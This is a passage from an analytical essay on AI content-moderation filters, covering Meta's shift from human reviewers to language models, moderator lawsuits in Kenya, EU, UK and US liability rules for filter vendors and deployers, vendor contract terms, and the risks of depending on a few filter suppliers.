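One of those petitioners is Abrham Meareg. In 2021 a group of men shot his father, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts accused him of links to Tigrayan rebels. The petitioners also want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the region's languages and cultures. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court relied on Facebook having a review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. Sama stopped the work three months after the filing. The next hearing, on November 12, 2026, was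 to cover Meta's objections to new evidence. If a platform replaces its review centres with software on foreign servers, future plaintiffs will no longer have this argument, though they will still have the one about advertising revenue.

The newest suit is about training AI. The workers say they had to label sexual and violent recordings for Meta, including some from its smart glasses, and sign a secrecy agreement that outlasts the job. They want the court to cancel the agreement and award them 3.6 billion shillings. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had announced the redundancies that April after losing the Meta contract.

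### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules and would strengthen its own systems and workforce. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

The change has been quicker than "the next few years" suggests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that language models were already doing about half of the reviewing by June and that Meta plans to go above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These are shares of the review work, so staff numbers won't necessarily fall as far, but outside contractors are already losing their jobs.

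According to the same report, Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says the reason is quality, not cost. Large savings are plausible. At Gray's pay and pace, each decision cost 14 to 19 cents in wages alone. At the same pace and the pay the Kenyan moderators claim, it would cost 2 to 3 cents. Hive's list price for judging a text is a twentieth of a cent.

Meta reports that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and finds 10% more violations. These figures are averages, so they are a better guide to the overall change than the larger improvements Meta reported earlier for particular harms. In March, for example, it reported that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

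The employees who complained to the Guardian about wrongful removals also said these mistakes had become harder to correct. According to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), one spoke of "skeleton teams", and some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré relays another complaint, from an employee who kept trying to reach certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

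These accounts are good evidence that particular failures happened and that it has become harder to get help. They can't establish an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may notice the software's failures more than its successes. Meta cut staff across the company at the same time, so some of the problems may come from having too few people to fix mistakes, whether people or software made them.

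Another problem with Meta's percentages is that they use the existing reviewers as the standard. If people still get 10% of cases wrong, in line with Zuckerberg's 2018 estimate, and review 3 million items a day, they make 300,000 mistakes a day, and 13% fewer would be 261,000. Meta could therefore be right about the improvement even if its employees see thousands of bad decisions a day. If the reviewers in the test worked at anything like Gray's pace, the comparison also doesn't measure how the software would do against people with more time. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to relabel a random sample of the software's and the reviewers' decisions, separately for each language, and check how many mistakes users got reversed.

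### How bought filters compare

A policy-reading filter could shorten the distance between the people who write a rule and whoever applies it. At CPL, rules from Facebook's policy team reached moderators through trainers who, according to Zaicev, sometimes knew less than the moderators did. A deployer can give a filter the exact wording of a rule and change it the same afternoon. But the filter doesn't ask the policy team about a slur it hasn't seen before, so the deployer learns that its rule is unclear only by reading the doubtful cases. The distance is greater with a fixed-policy filter, because the vendor's staff wrote the rules without knowing the platform.

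Human moderators and AI vendors both have an incentive to score well. An employer's auditors calculated its moderators' accuracy scores, while vendors often calculate their own benchmark scores. Contracts for both mostly pay for volume. Hive charges the same for a wrong label as for a right one, and an outsourcing firm that bills by the hour earns no more when a moderator stops to think. Automated filters avoid some problems with human moderators, such as rushing at the end of a shift and disputing lost accuracy points. But a vendor can choose a threshold that makes its product look good, so the deployer needs its own auditors whether it uses moderators or a filter.

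Filters also need human labour that buyers rarely see. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals, points out that training automated detection requires large volumes of examples labelled by a workforce as invisible as the moderators. Meta's language models learned from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Without reviewers, there would be no fresh decisions about new slang and scams for models to learn from.

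AI moderation can require much less human labour, though, because one labelled video can help a filter recognise many others, and language models did most of the labelling for Iris and CoPE. The best argument for replacing human moderators is that it could spare many people from watching torture for a living. A deployer that cares about the remaining workers should ask its vendor who labelled the training data, what they saw, and what care they received.

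Outsourcing also separates moderation from product design. Moderators in Dublin could delete a rumour but couldn't change how quickly it spread. A team at Facebook's headquarters helped launch a feature in Sri Lanka that let users share only posts from their friends, which slowed some inflammatory posts without anyone having to judge them. A filter vendor is no better placed than CPL was to suggest such a change, because it sees only the messages, not the product. DoorDash, which built its own system, could connect the filter's scores to a button that lets a courier cancel an order. Blackwell blames a deeper conflict between growth and user safety, which would remain even if all moderators worked alongside the engineers.

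Companies that supply human moderators are much easier to replace than vendors of moderation APIs. When Cognizant left the business, Facebook said it would expand at a Texas site that another company ran, and in Nairobi it moved from Sama to Majorel. Facebook owned both the rules and the reviewing software, so a new firm mainly had to supply people. Many of Sama's foreign moderators lost their permission to work in Kenya along with their jobs. With a moderation API, the vendor owns the classifier, so a customer that leaves has to replace that too. A deployer that uses an open-weight filter regains some of the control Facebook had.

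### Where the comparison fails

Different moderators make different mistakes. Another moderator might have left Gray's picture of the baby online, and a second look on appeal might have changed the result. A filter's makers can set it to give the same answer to every copy of the picture, on every customer's platform. This is a great improvement when the answer is right, since nobody has to watch the same killing hundreds of times. But a wrong answer is repeated on every platform, and an appeal to the same filter won't correct it.

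Meta is also a poor example of a company buying filters, because it is bringing the work in-house. It had been using Google's Gemini, but The Decoder reports that it recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Barrett also proposed moving moderation in-house, but with twice as many people. Meta is doing it with far fewer, so its results won't be much of a test of his proposal either. A forum with 20,000 messages a day doesn't have Meta's engineers or a review centre to close, so its realistic alternative to buying a filter may be a few volunteers.

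Human moderators could also tell outsiders about their work. Barrett learned about the scoring disputes from people who had been through them, and Kenyan courts are hearing from moderators despite the secrecy agreements. In 2023 more than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. With a filter, the only record is its logs, and the deployer and the vendor decide who can read them.

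## Who is responsible when a filter fails

A filter's mistake can raise three separate legal questions: who must compensate someone who was hurt, who can be fined by a regulator, and who must tell a user why their post was removed. A different company may be responsible in each case, and sometimes nobody is. Responsibility also depends on the kind of mistake, because the law treats missing a violation quite differently from removing acceptable content.

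### A platform's duties in the EU

The Digital Services Act puts its moderation duties on the company that offers the service to users. A vendor that only scores posts for a platform doesn't owe these duties to the platform's users.

The Act gives users the most rights when a platform removes or restricts their content. Under Article 17, the platform has to tell the user which law or rule it relied on, which facts it considered, and whether it used automation to find the post or decide what to do with it. This applies even to small hosting companies. A moderation API score of 0.83 doesn't include those reasons, so the platform has to work them out itself.

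Platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and Article 20 bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover, are exempt. Every other platform needs qualified people to handle appeals, no matter how much of its moderation is automated.

The rules on missed violations are much looser. A platform generally isn't liable for a user's illegal post if it doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. It has no general duty to search for such posts, and it doesn't lose its protection by searching voluntarily. The case is harder when a filter scores a threat at 0.83 and the post then waits a day for review. The score alone probably doesn't count as knowledge, since it could easily be wrong, but the platform is in a much weaker position once a moderator has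 opened the post.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who report an illegal post are entitled to a decision, and on larger platforms they can complain if the post stays up. Someone harmed by a post that nobody reported has no similar right to an explanation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so a filter that keeps missing the same harm could put them in breach. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and users can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach.

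### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the preamble, in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts however the customer gets it, including as an online service, so a moderation API should count as well.

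Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't count by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. Likewise, if a guard model fails to stop a bank's chatbot from giving bad investment advice, a customer who loses savings has to rely on other laws.

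The directive is nearly useless against wrongful blocking because it does not cover purely financial losses, such as the month's income a musician loses when a filter gets her account suspended. Deletion could be an exception. If a filter mistakes family photos for pornography and the platform deletes them, the owner might have a claim for the lost data, though usually not if the photos can be restored from a backup for free.

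Harm that a filter misses is more likely to qualify. A company that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer even if someone else built it, so a deployer that sells a chatbot under its own brand is liable for the whole chatbot, including the filter it bought. The vendor is also liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the filter made the chatbot defective. An injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and no contract can remove that right.

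A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". A self-harm filter seems to fit this description. But a filter with 93% recall misses 7% of violations when it is working normally, and it would be strange to call it defective each time it misses one. Courts also have to consider other circumstances, including how the vendor presented the product and who was going to use it. A vendor that promised schools near-perfect detection would find it harder to defend itself than one that had published its recall.

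The maker of a component has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The vendor of a policy-reading filter will surely argue that a policy is an instruction, and no court has yet had the chance to decide. Manufacturers also normally have a defence if they can show that a product was probably not defective when they released it. That defence isn't available if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, so a vendor whose update made its hosted filter worse couldn't use it.

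Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence and presume a defect if it doesn't. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. A deployer should therefore record the policy, threshold, model version and score behind each decision. People have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the deployer may need to keep those records for a long time, even if it would rather not store teenagers' private messages.

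Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. If a commercial chatbot contains a volunteer group's filter and the filter fails, the chatbot's manufacturer is liable and the group isn't. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the open-weight filters that Mistral and OpenAI give away, because both companies sell AI models and supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity. Downloadable weights also may not qualify as open-source software, which the preamble describes as having openly shared source code.

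Many countries aren't ready to apply the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national laws, while twelve other countries had drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Outcomes may also differ between countries that meet the deadline. Companies can normally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but Finland doesn't allow this defence.

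A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability rules back, while the centre-right thinks the EU's AI Act is enough. One of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

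### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act also puts its duties on the platform. Under the Act, the provider of a service where users share content is the entity that controls who can use it, "and that entity alone". A platform can pay an outsourcing firm or a filter vendor to do its moderation, but Ofcom will still enforce the duties against the platform. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also demand information from other companies that hold it, which could include the vendor.

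Platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content since March 2025, and children's exposure to harmful content since July 2025. These duties concern a platform's systems, so a single missed post isn't automatically a breach, but using a filter without checking whether it works could be.

Users can complain about wrongful removals, including when a platform uses automated detection in a way its terms don't allow for. The terms must also tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if the platform removes their content in violation of those terms. When a filter misses harmful content, the Act gives victims no general right to compensation. They have to rely on older law, and it is doubtful whether Britain's product liability statute of 1987 covers software that isn't part of a physical product.

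The Act doesn't mention most chatbots by name. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers services that let users share chatbots or AI-generated content with each other, and tools that search multiple websites. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user and doesn't search the web could fall outside that description.

### What American law protects

In the United States, Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives filter makers strong protection from liability when they block something. It covers companies that give others the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. A better-known part of Section 230 shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

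Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The court held that because Prodigy chose to filter its message boards, it was responsible for what the filtering missed. A company could avoid that risk by not filtering at all, and Congress wanted to remove this incentive.

The leading case on filter makers is *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its software and agreed to see adverts. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them, and Zango said users couldn't effectively override the block. The court held that Kaspersky was protected from liability whether or not they could. Customers who disliked Kaspersky's choices could uninstall its software and buy another company's.

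Section 230(c)(2) protects platforms for their own removals only if they act in good faith. Its provision for filter makers has no such condition, and Zango argued too late that the court should read one into it. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried about secret blocking. For instance, a browser maker could hide search results that criticised it or favoured its competitors, and users who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to switch browsers.

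Ten years later, in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that Section 230 doesn't protect blocking driven by a wish to hurt a competitor. Both companies sold security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. Then Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's two most popular programs as potentially unwanted. The court ruled that Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue, but didn't decide whether Malwarebytes had meant to hurt Enigma. Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute has no exception for competitors and that only Congress could add one.

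Rawlinson's reading is closer to the words of the statute, but the majority's rule is sensible for AI filters. Several vendors also sell AI models and could write or train a filter that flags messages recommending a rival's model.

The appeals court later held that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" could be false advertising, but that "potentially unwanted program" wasn't a statement of fact that Enigma could sue over. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, recounts Malwarebytes' reply that it had disclosed its definitions, so a reasonable customer wouldn't have thought Enigma's products were malware. The law professor Goldman strongly criticises these rulings in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*. A cautious vendor might still prefer a label such as "unwanted promotion" to "scam".

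Neither case involved an AI filter, and the protection may depend on how the vendor supplies the filter. Kaspersky qualified because its customers' software connected to its update servers, which satisfied a requirement that many users have access to a server. A moderation API easily meets this requirement, but an open-weight filter that runs entirely on a deployer's own computers might not.

The provision also fits poorly when a filter misses harmful content. A vendor could argue that selling an imperfect filter still counts as providing the means of blocking, but the victim would be complaining that the filter didn't block something. A platform can rely on the better-known part of Section 230 if the harm came from a user's post. That defense is much harder to make for a chatbot's answers, because the company's system wrote them.

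It may also now take longer to get a lawsuit dismissed. On 10 August 2026, the same appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. In a critical analysis on Techdirt's *section 230* page, Mike Masnick argues that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. Large companies can afford a long case that they eventually win, but for a small filter vendor the legal costs could be as bad as losing.

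### Workado's 98%

Vendors can also face regulatory action over what they claim about a filter. Workado advertised more than 98% accuracy for a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, objected. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text, but the model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53% of the time.

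An official at the Federal Trade Commission said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be slightly unfair, because the 53% measures only how much AI-generated text the tool caught. A coin toss would also flag half of everything written by people, and the agency's analysis gives no false-positive rate for the tool. Still, a tool that misses nearly half of AI-generated text is far from 98% accurate.

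The Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the agency compliance reports. The proposed order didn't require a payment and was to last 20 years.

The same reasoning applies to moderation filters, although Workado's product wasn't one. A vendor that tests a filter on public benchmarks and then advertises it to game forums as "95% accurate" hasn't shown that it is that accurate on their content. Naming the benchmark would make the claim much safer. The official also warned that misleading claims make it harder for honest providers to reach customers, which is essentially Akerlof's point about used cars. But one settlement with a small company is a weak deterrent,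 and it doesn't help deployers cover the cost of a bad filter.

### What vendors promise in their contracts

A deployer that wants its money back usually has to rely on the contract. The table compares three vendors' standard business terms as of 2025. Large customers can negotiate, and anyone signing now should check the current versions.

| Term | AWS | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
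| Warranty | None; AWS provides services "as is" | Online services meet their service-level agreements, mainly about availability | Services broadly match their documentation |
| Cap on liability | What the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months | The same, or $5,000 for free products | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Legal claims the vendor will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
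| Audit | Reports on security | Reports on security | Reports on security |
| Notice of changes | 12 months before removing important functions | 30 days if the customer has to act to avoid serious disruption | The moderation guide warns of continuous upgrades |

None of these warranties guarantees a level of recall or a maximum false-positive rate. OpenAI's comes closest, since a deployer could complain if the filter didn't work as documented, but documentation rarely guarantees that a filter will catch a particular message.

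The caps are the biggest problem for small customers. If a deployer pays €4,000 a year and a failure costs it €400,000, it can recover at most 1% from the vendor. A customer that uses only OpenAI's free moderation API has paid nothing, so its cap could be zero.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. The vendors in the table will defend a customer if a third party sues over a claim that the service infringes a patent or copyright, but they make no similar promise for a missed threat or a wrongful removal. AWS's terms also require customers to indemnify AWS for claims arising from their use of its services.

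A filter can also change a great deal without triggering the notice rules. AWS could retrain a classifier so that the same message scored 0.6 instead of 0.8, without removing any function. OpenAI is more open about such changes and tells developers in its guide that they may have to recalibrate any rules based on scores, but developers have to notice for themselves when this is needed.

Open-weight filters avoid silent updates, but the deployer gives up nearly all contractual protection. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers no warranties and excludes the maker's liability as far as the law allows.

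These terms are harsh, but they make sense for a vendor that charges a twentieth of a cent per message. The vendor doesn't know whether a message comes from a recipe site or a suicide helpline, and it can't insure every customer's business at that price. *Emerging Market Trend* (2023), advice on outsourced moderation from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends setting clear expectations before the work starts and auditing the supplier continually. For a hosted filter, a useful contract would also let the customer stay on a fixed model version, require the vendor to give notice before changing that version, and allow the customer to publish its own test results.

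### Failures that became public

The best-documented failure of a bought filter comes from a school district. Gaggle sells software that scans students' school accounts for signs of danger. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had alerted the district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one photography class, the software flagged students' pictures as nudity and the files disappeared from their accounts. Students with backups were able to show the pictures were harmless.

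A precision of about a third is far too low for deleting files without a person checking them first. Gaggle also uses human reviewers, so the software may not be the source of all the errors. When students sued over the monitoring, they sued the school district that had deployed it.

Journalists got the numbers through a public records request, which a private platform doesn't have to answer. People rarely complain about a message the filter missed. When a filter wrongly removes a post, the platform has to tell a European user that it used automation, but not who supplied it. Vendors and deployers also have good commercial reasons to settle quietly. The lack of famous cases is therefore weak evidence that bought filters rarely fail.

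The best-known lawsuits about chatbots and teenagers mostly concern companies' own safety systems. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is correct, the filter worked fairly well but OpenAI didn't respond adequately to the flags, a problem that buying a better filter wouldn't have fixed.

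Another case addressed supplier liability more directly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims to proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims and let the teenager's mother sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either was liable.

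### A missed message

Suppose a European company sells a homework chatbot for teenagers and buys a policy-reading filter from a vendor for €4,000 a year. When the filter flags a message about self-harm, the chatbot shows a helpline number and alerts a counsellor. One Tuesday a girl writes, "Don't worry, after Friday I won't be anyone's problem." The filter doesn't flag it. She injures herself on Friday and survives. Her medical costs and other losses come to €400,000.

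An investigation finds three causes:

- The company's policy told the filter to flag messages "in which a user threatens self-harm", and didn't mention indirect statements.
- The company had raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 because counsellors were getting too many false alarms.
- The vendor had updated the model a week earlier, without notice, to make it less sensitive to figures of speech.

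The investigators run the message through both versions of the model, with the original policy and with one that covers indirect statements.

| Policy | Score from the old model | Score from the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Covers indirect statements | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The filter would have caught the message if the company had written a better policy (a score of 0.86) or kept its old threshold of 0.50 (the message scored 0.64), or if the vendor had not updated the model (a score of 0.82). All three choices were necessary for the failure, so identifying the causes doesn't tell us who should pay. Counting them doesn't either, because the count depends on how they are divided. The company made two of the three choices, which might suggest that it should pay two-thirds, but the split becomes half and half if the vendor's update and its failure to announce the update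 count separately.

If the new directive applies, the girl can claim the full €400,000 from the company, which sold the chatbot under its own name. She can also claim it from the vendor if the filter was defective. The vendor will blame the company's vague policy. She can reply that the old model flagged the message under the same policy, so the update must have contributed. Both companies can also argue that the alert might not have changed what she did, but a counsellor would have had three days to reach her.

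If the company pays first, it can try to recover some of the money from the vendor. A cap like those above would limit this to €4,000, unless national contract law overrides the cap. A vendor that counts as a small enterprise can even have its customer waive the right to recover anything under the directive. If the girl sues the vendor first, the cap doesn't limit her claim, but an indemnity like AWS's might let the vendor recover the money from the company.

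Her parents may find it harder to get an explanation, because the Digital Services Act requires reasons for restricting content, and in this case nobody restricted any. They would probably learn about the update only through a lawsuit.

### Who should pay?

The argument for making the deployer pay starts with the control it had. The deployer wrote the policy and set the threshold, it alone knew that its users were teenagers, and it earns money from them. It could also have added protections that don't depend on the filter, such as a helpline button that is always visible.

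All three points are true, but the company's choice of threshold is less decisive because it chose 0.80 for a model that gave this message 0.82. After the update, the same threshold made the filter much less sensitive, a change the company hadn't chosen and may never have accepted. Knowing the users' ages matters less if the vendor advertises its filter for children's products. And although the company earns money from the teenagers, it may not be able to afford to compensate one of them, since a small company might go bankrupt first.

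The argument for holding the vendor responsible is mostly about cost. The vendor knew about the update and could have emailed all its customers for almost nothing, while each customer would have had to test the filter constantly to find out. A vendor can also spread the cost of rare accidents over many customers.

A vendor would answer that it can't test an update against thousands of private policies, and that an email about the update helps only if customers act on it. With 100 customers like this one and one such accident a year, the vendor would also have to charge each customer another €4,000 to cover the loss, doubling the price. Some deployers might then go without a filter, and companies might stop giving filters away. This is a good argument against making vendors pay for every miss, but not against making them pay for misses caused by unannounced changes, since they can avoid that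 cost by sending the email.

Making both the vendor and the deployer liable protects the victim best. She can't see the contract or the model versions, and shouldn't have to work out which company made which mistake before anyone pays her medical bills. The two companies can divide the cost afterwards, and each still has a reason to be careful. But a small deployer has to accept the vendor's standard terms, so the division may reflect bargaining power more than fault. Joint liability can also make a rich company pay for a poor one's mistakes.

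I think that last problem is worth accepting, because otherwise an injured teenager bears the loss when one of the companies can't pay. Between the companies, the fairest rule probably depends on notice. If the vendor announces an update and lets customers keep the old version for, say, 60 days, a deployer that doesn't retest should bear the loss from its own policy and threshold. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the vendor should bear the loss from any message that the old version would have caught under the same settings, and the cap shouldn't apply.

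In this case the vendor would pay, even though the company's policy was poor, because the policy was good enough to catch this message until the vendor changed the model. If the old version had missed it too, the company should have paid. To settle such disputes, somebody has to keep the old model available and record which version checked each message.

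## Dependence on a few suppliers

The market for filters can be concentrated in three ways. A few companies may make most of the sales, many sellers may build on the same underlying model, or many platforms may apply the same rules. Any of these can happen without the others. One vendor of a policy-reading filter could serve a thousand forums, each with its own policy. Fifty start-ups could compete on price while all sending their customers' messages to the same OpenAI model. Platforms can also remove the same people without sharing a supplier. After Apple took the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones off iTunes, other platforms soon removed him too (Douek, *The Rise of Content Cartels*, 2020).

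### Takeovers

Duco counted 222 vendors in 2024, which suggests that sellers aren't scarce, but the count doesn't show how much of the market the largest ones have. Since then, bigger companies, mostly sellers of computer security, have bought several makers of guardrails, which are filters and other checks on AI systems. Check Point, an Israeli security company, bought the Zurich firm Lakera in 2025. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives that price as an estimate and lists three similar deals: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, and Tenable bought Apex. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, bought Chatterbox Labs.

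These buyers mostly want to add guardrails to a larger product. Red Hat says it made its purchase because guardrails and safety testing have become "table stakes" for platforms that run AI models. Customers of the larger product may benefit because they get a filter without signing another contract. But a deployer that wanted only the filter now depends on a company for which the filter is a minor feature.

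Harvey's purchase of Guardrails AI in September 2026 is more worrying for existing customers, because Harvey sells AI agents for legal work, not filters. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Harvey has more than 3,000 customers. Guardrails AI made an open-source framework that lets developers attach checks, called validators, to an AI application. It gets more than 250,000 downloads a month, although that overstates the number of users if automated systems download it repeatedly. Harvey (2026) announced that the Guardrails AI team would immediately start work on Harvey's own AI projects, but didn't say what would happen to the framework or its users.

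Some of those users had just lost a Guardrails AI service that ran model-based validators on the company's own servers. Guardrails AI set August 6, 2026 as the final cutoff for the service and for its private registry of validators, but AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI* gives August 25. Customers can still download the validators, but they have to run any models themselves or pay someone else to. The service ended about two weeks before Harvey announced the purchase, though there is no public evidence that the sale caused the closure.

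Open-source projects can also stop being maintained without a takeover. The maintainers of LLM Guard, a popular library of checks, made its code read-only on July 9, 2026, according to Ben's post *LLM Guard Is Archived* on a vendor's blog. The library still works and its licence still applies, but nobody is fixing its bugs.

### The end of Perspective API

A far more widely used filter, Perspective API, closes at the end of 2026. Google's Jigsaw has offered it for free since 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the filter handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems.

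Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and isn't offering direct help with migration. It says on the Perspective API site that there is less demand for such a standalone tool and that it wants to work on new challenges. Existing users had at least ten months to leave, which is generous for a free service, but some found out by accident. On the support site for Discourse, a forum program with a Perspective plugin, one forum owner noticed the closure while switching off the plugin. The thread on *Discourse Google Perspective API* directs such owners to general-purpose language models.

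Dependence on a supplier is a harder problem for researchers than for newspapers, because researchers who want to compare results with last year's need the same filter, not just one that works. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to remove toxic text from training data.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, so those researchers couldn't rely on it to stay the same even while it was running. When another team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. After December, nobody will be able to repeat such a check on new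 texts, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

Using one tool for several jobs also hid its mistakes. Perspective tends to over-flag African-American English, so developers who filtered training data with it removed too much of that dialect. They couldn't detect this loss by testing the finished model with Perspective.

### One model under many brands

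Most makers of filters start from a general-purpose language model, called the base model, and train it further. In 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues listed the base models of eleven filters. Those eleven and their own filter, CoPE, are built on models from five companies.

| Maker of the base model | Filters |
| --- | --- |
| Meta | BingoGuard, GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 4, SafetyAnalyst |
| Mistral | Mistral's moderation API, STAND-Guard, WildGuard |
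| Google | CoPE, ShieldGemma |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, omni-moderation |
| IBM | Granite Guardian |

The table doesn't measure market share. Some of these filters are research projects with few users, and large vendors such as Hive aren't in the table.

CoPE depends on both Google and OpenAI. It adds a small set of trained weights to Google's Gemma 2, and SafetyKit, the tool that drafted its training labels, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone who has downloaded CoPE and Gemma 2 can keep using them even if Google stops supporting Gemma and OpenAI retires GPT-4. But if GPT-4 mislabeled a certain kind of joke, CoPE may have learned the same error, and switching suppliers would not correct it.

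A filter that calls another company's model every time is more fragile. Vettly's *Migrate from Perspective API* offers a "drop-in replacement" for Perspective that runs on OpenAI's free service. A newspaper that switches to Vettly's free option will depend on OpenAI instead of Google. If it then signs up with OpenAI directly as a backup, both suppliers will be providing the same filter, and both will stop working if OpenAI withdraws the service. A deployer should therefore ask each vendor which model it uses, whose computers run it, and what would happen if that company withdrew it.

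### When every filter makes the same mistake

Suppose five platforms each wrongly block 2% of acceptable posts. If their filters make mistakes independently, the chance that all five block a given acceptable post is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use the same filter with the same settings, the chance is 2%.

Independence means that an acceptable post blocked by one filter is no more likely than other acceptable posts to be blocked by another. That's unrealistic, because some acceptable posts are easier to misjudge than others. Suppose 4% of acceptable posts contain something alarming, such as a quoted slur. Each filter blocks a random half of these and no other acceptable posts, so each still blocks 2% overall. The chance that all five block an acceptable post is now 0.04 × 0.5⁵, or 1 in 800.

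| How the five filters relate | All five block an acceptable post | At least one blocks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent mistakes | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |
| Trouble with the same 4% of posts | 0.125% | 3.9% |
| One shared filter, same settings | 2% | 2% |

The total number of wrongful blocks is the same in every row, but sharing a filter concentrates them on fewer posts. The people who wrote those posts can't publish them anywhere, which is usually much worse than being blocked by one platform out of five.

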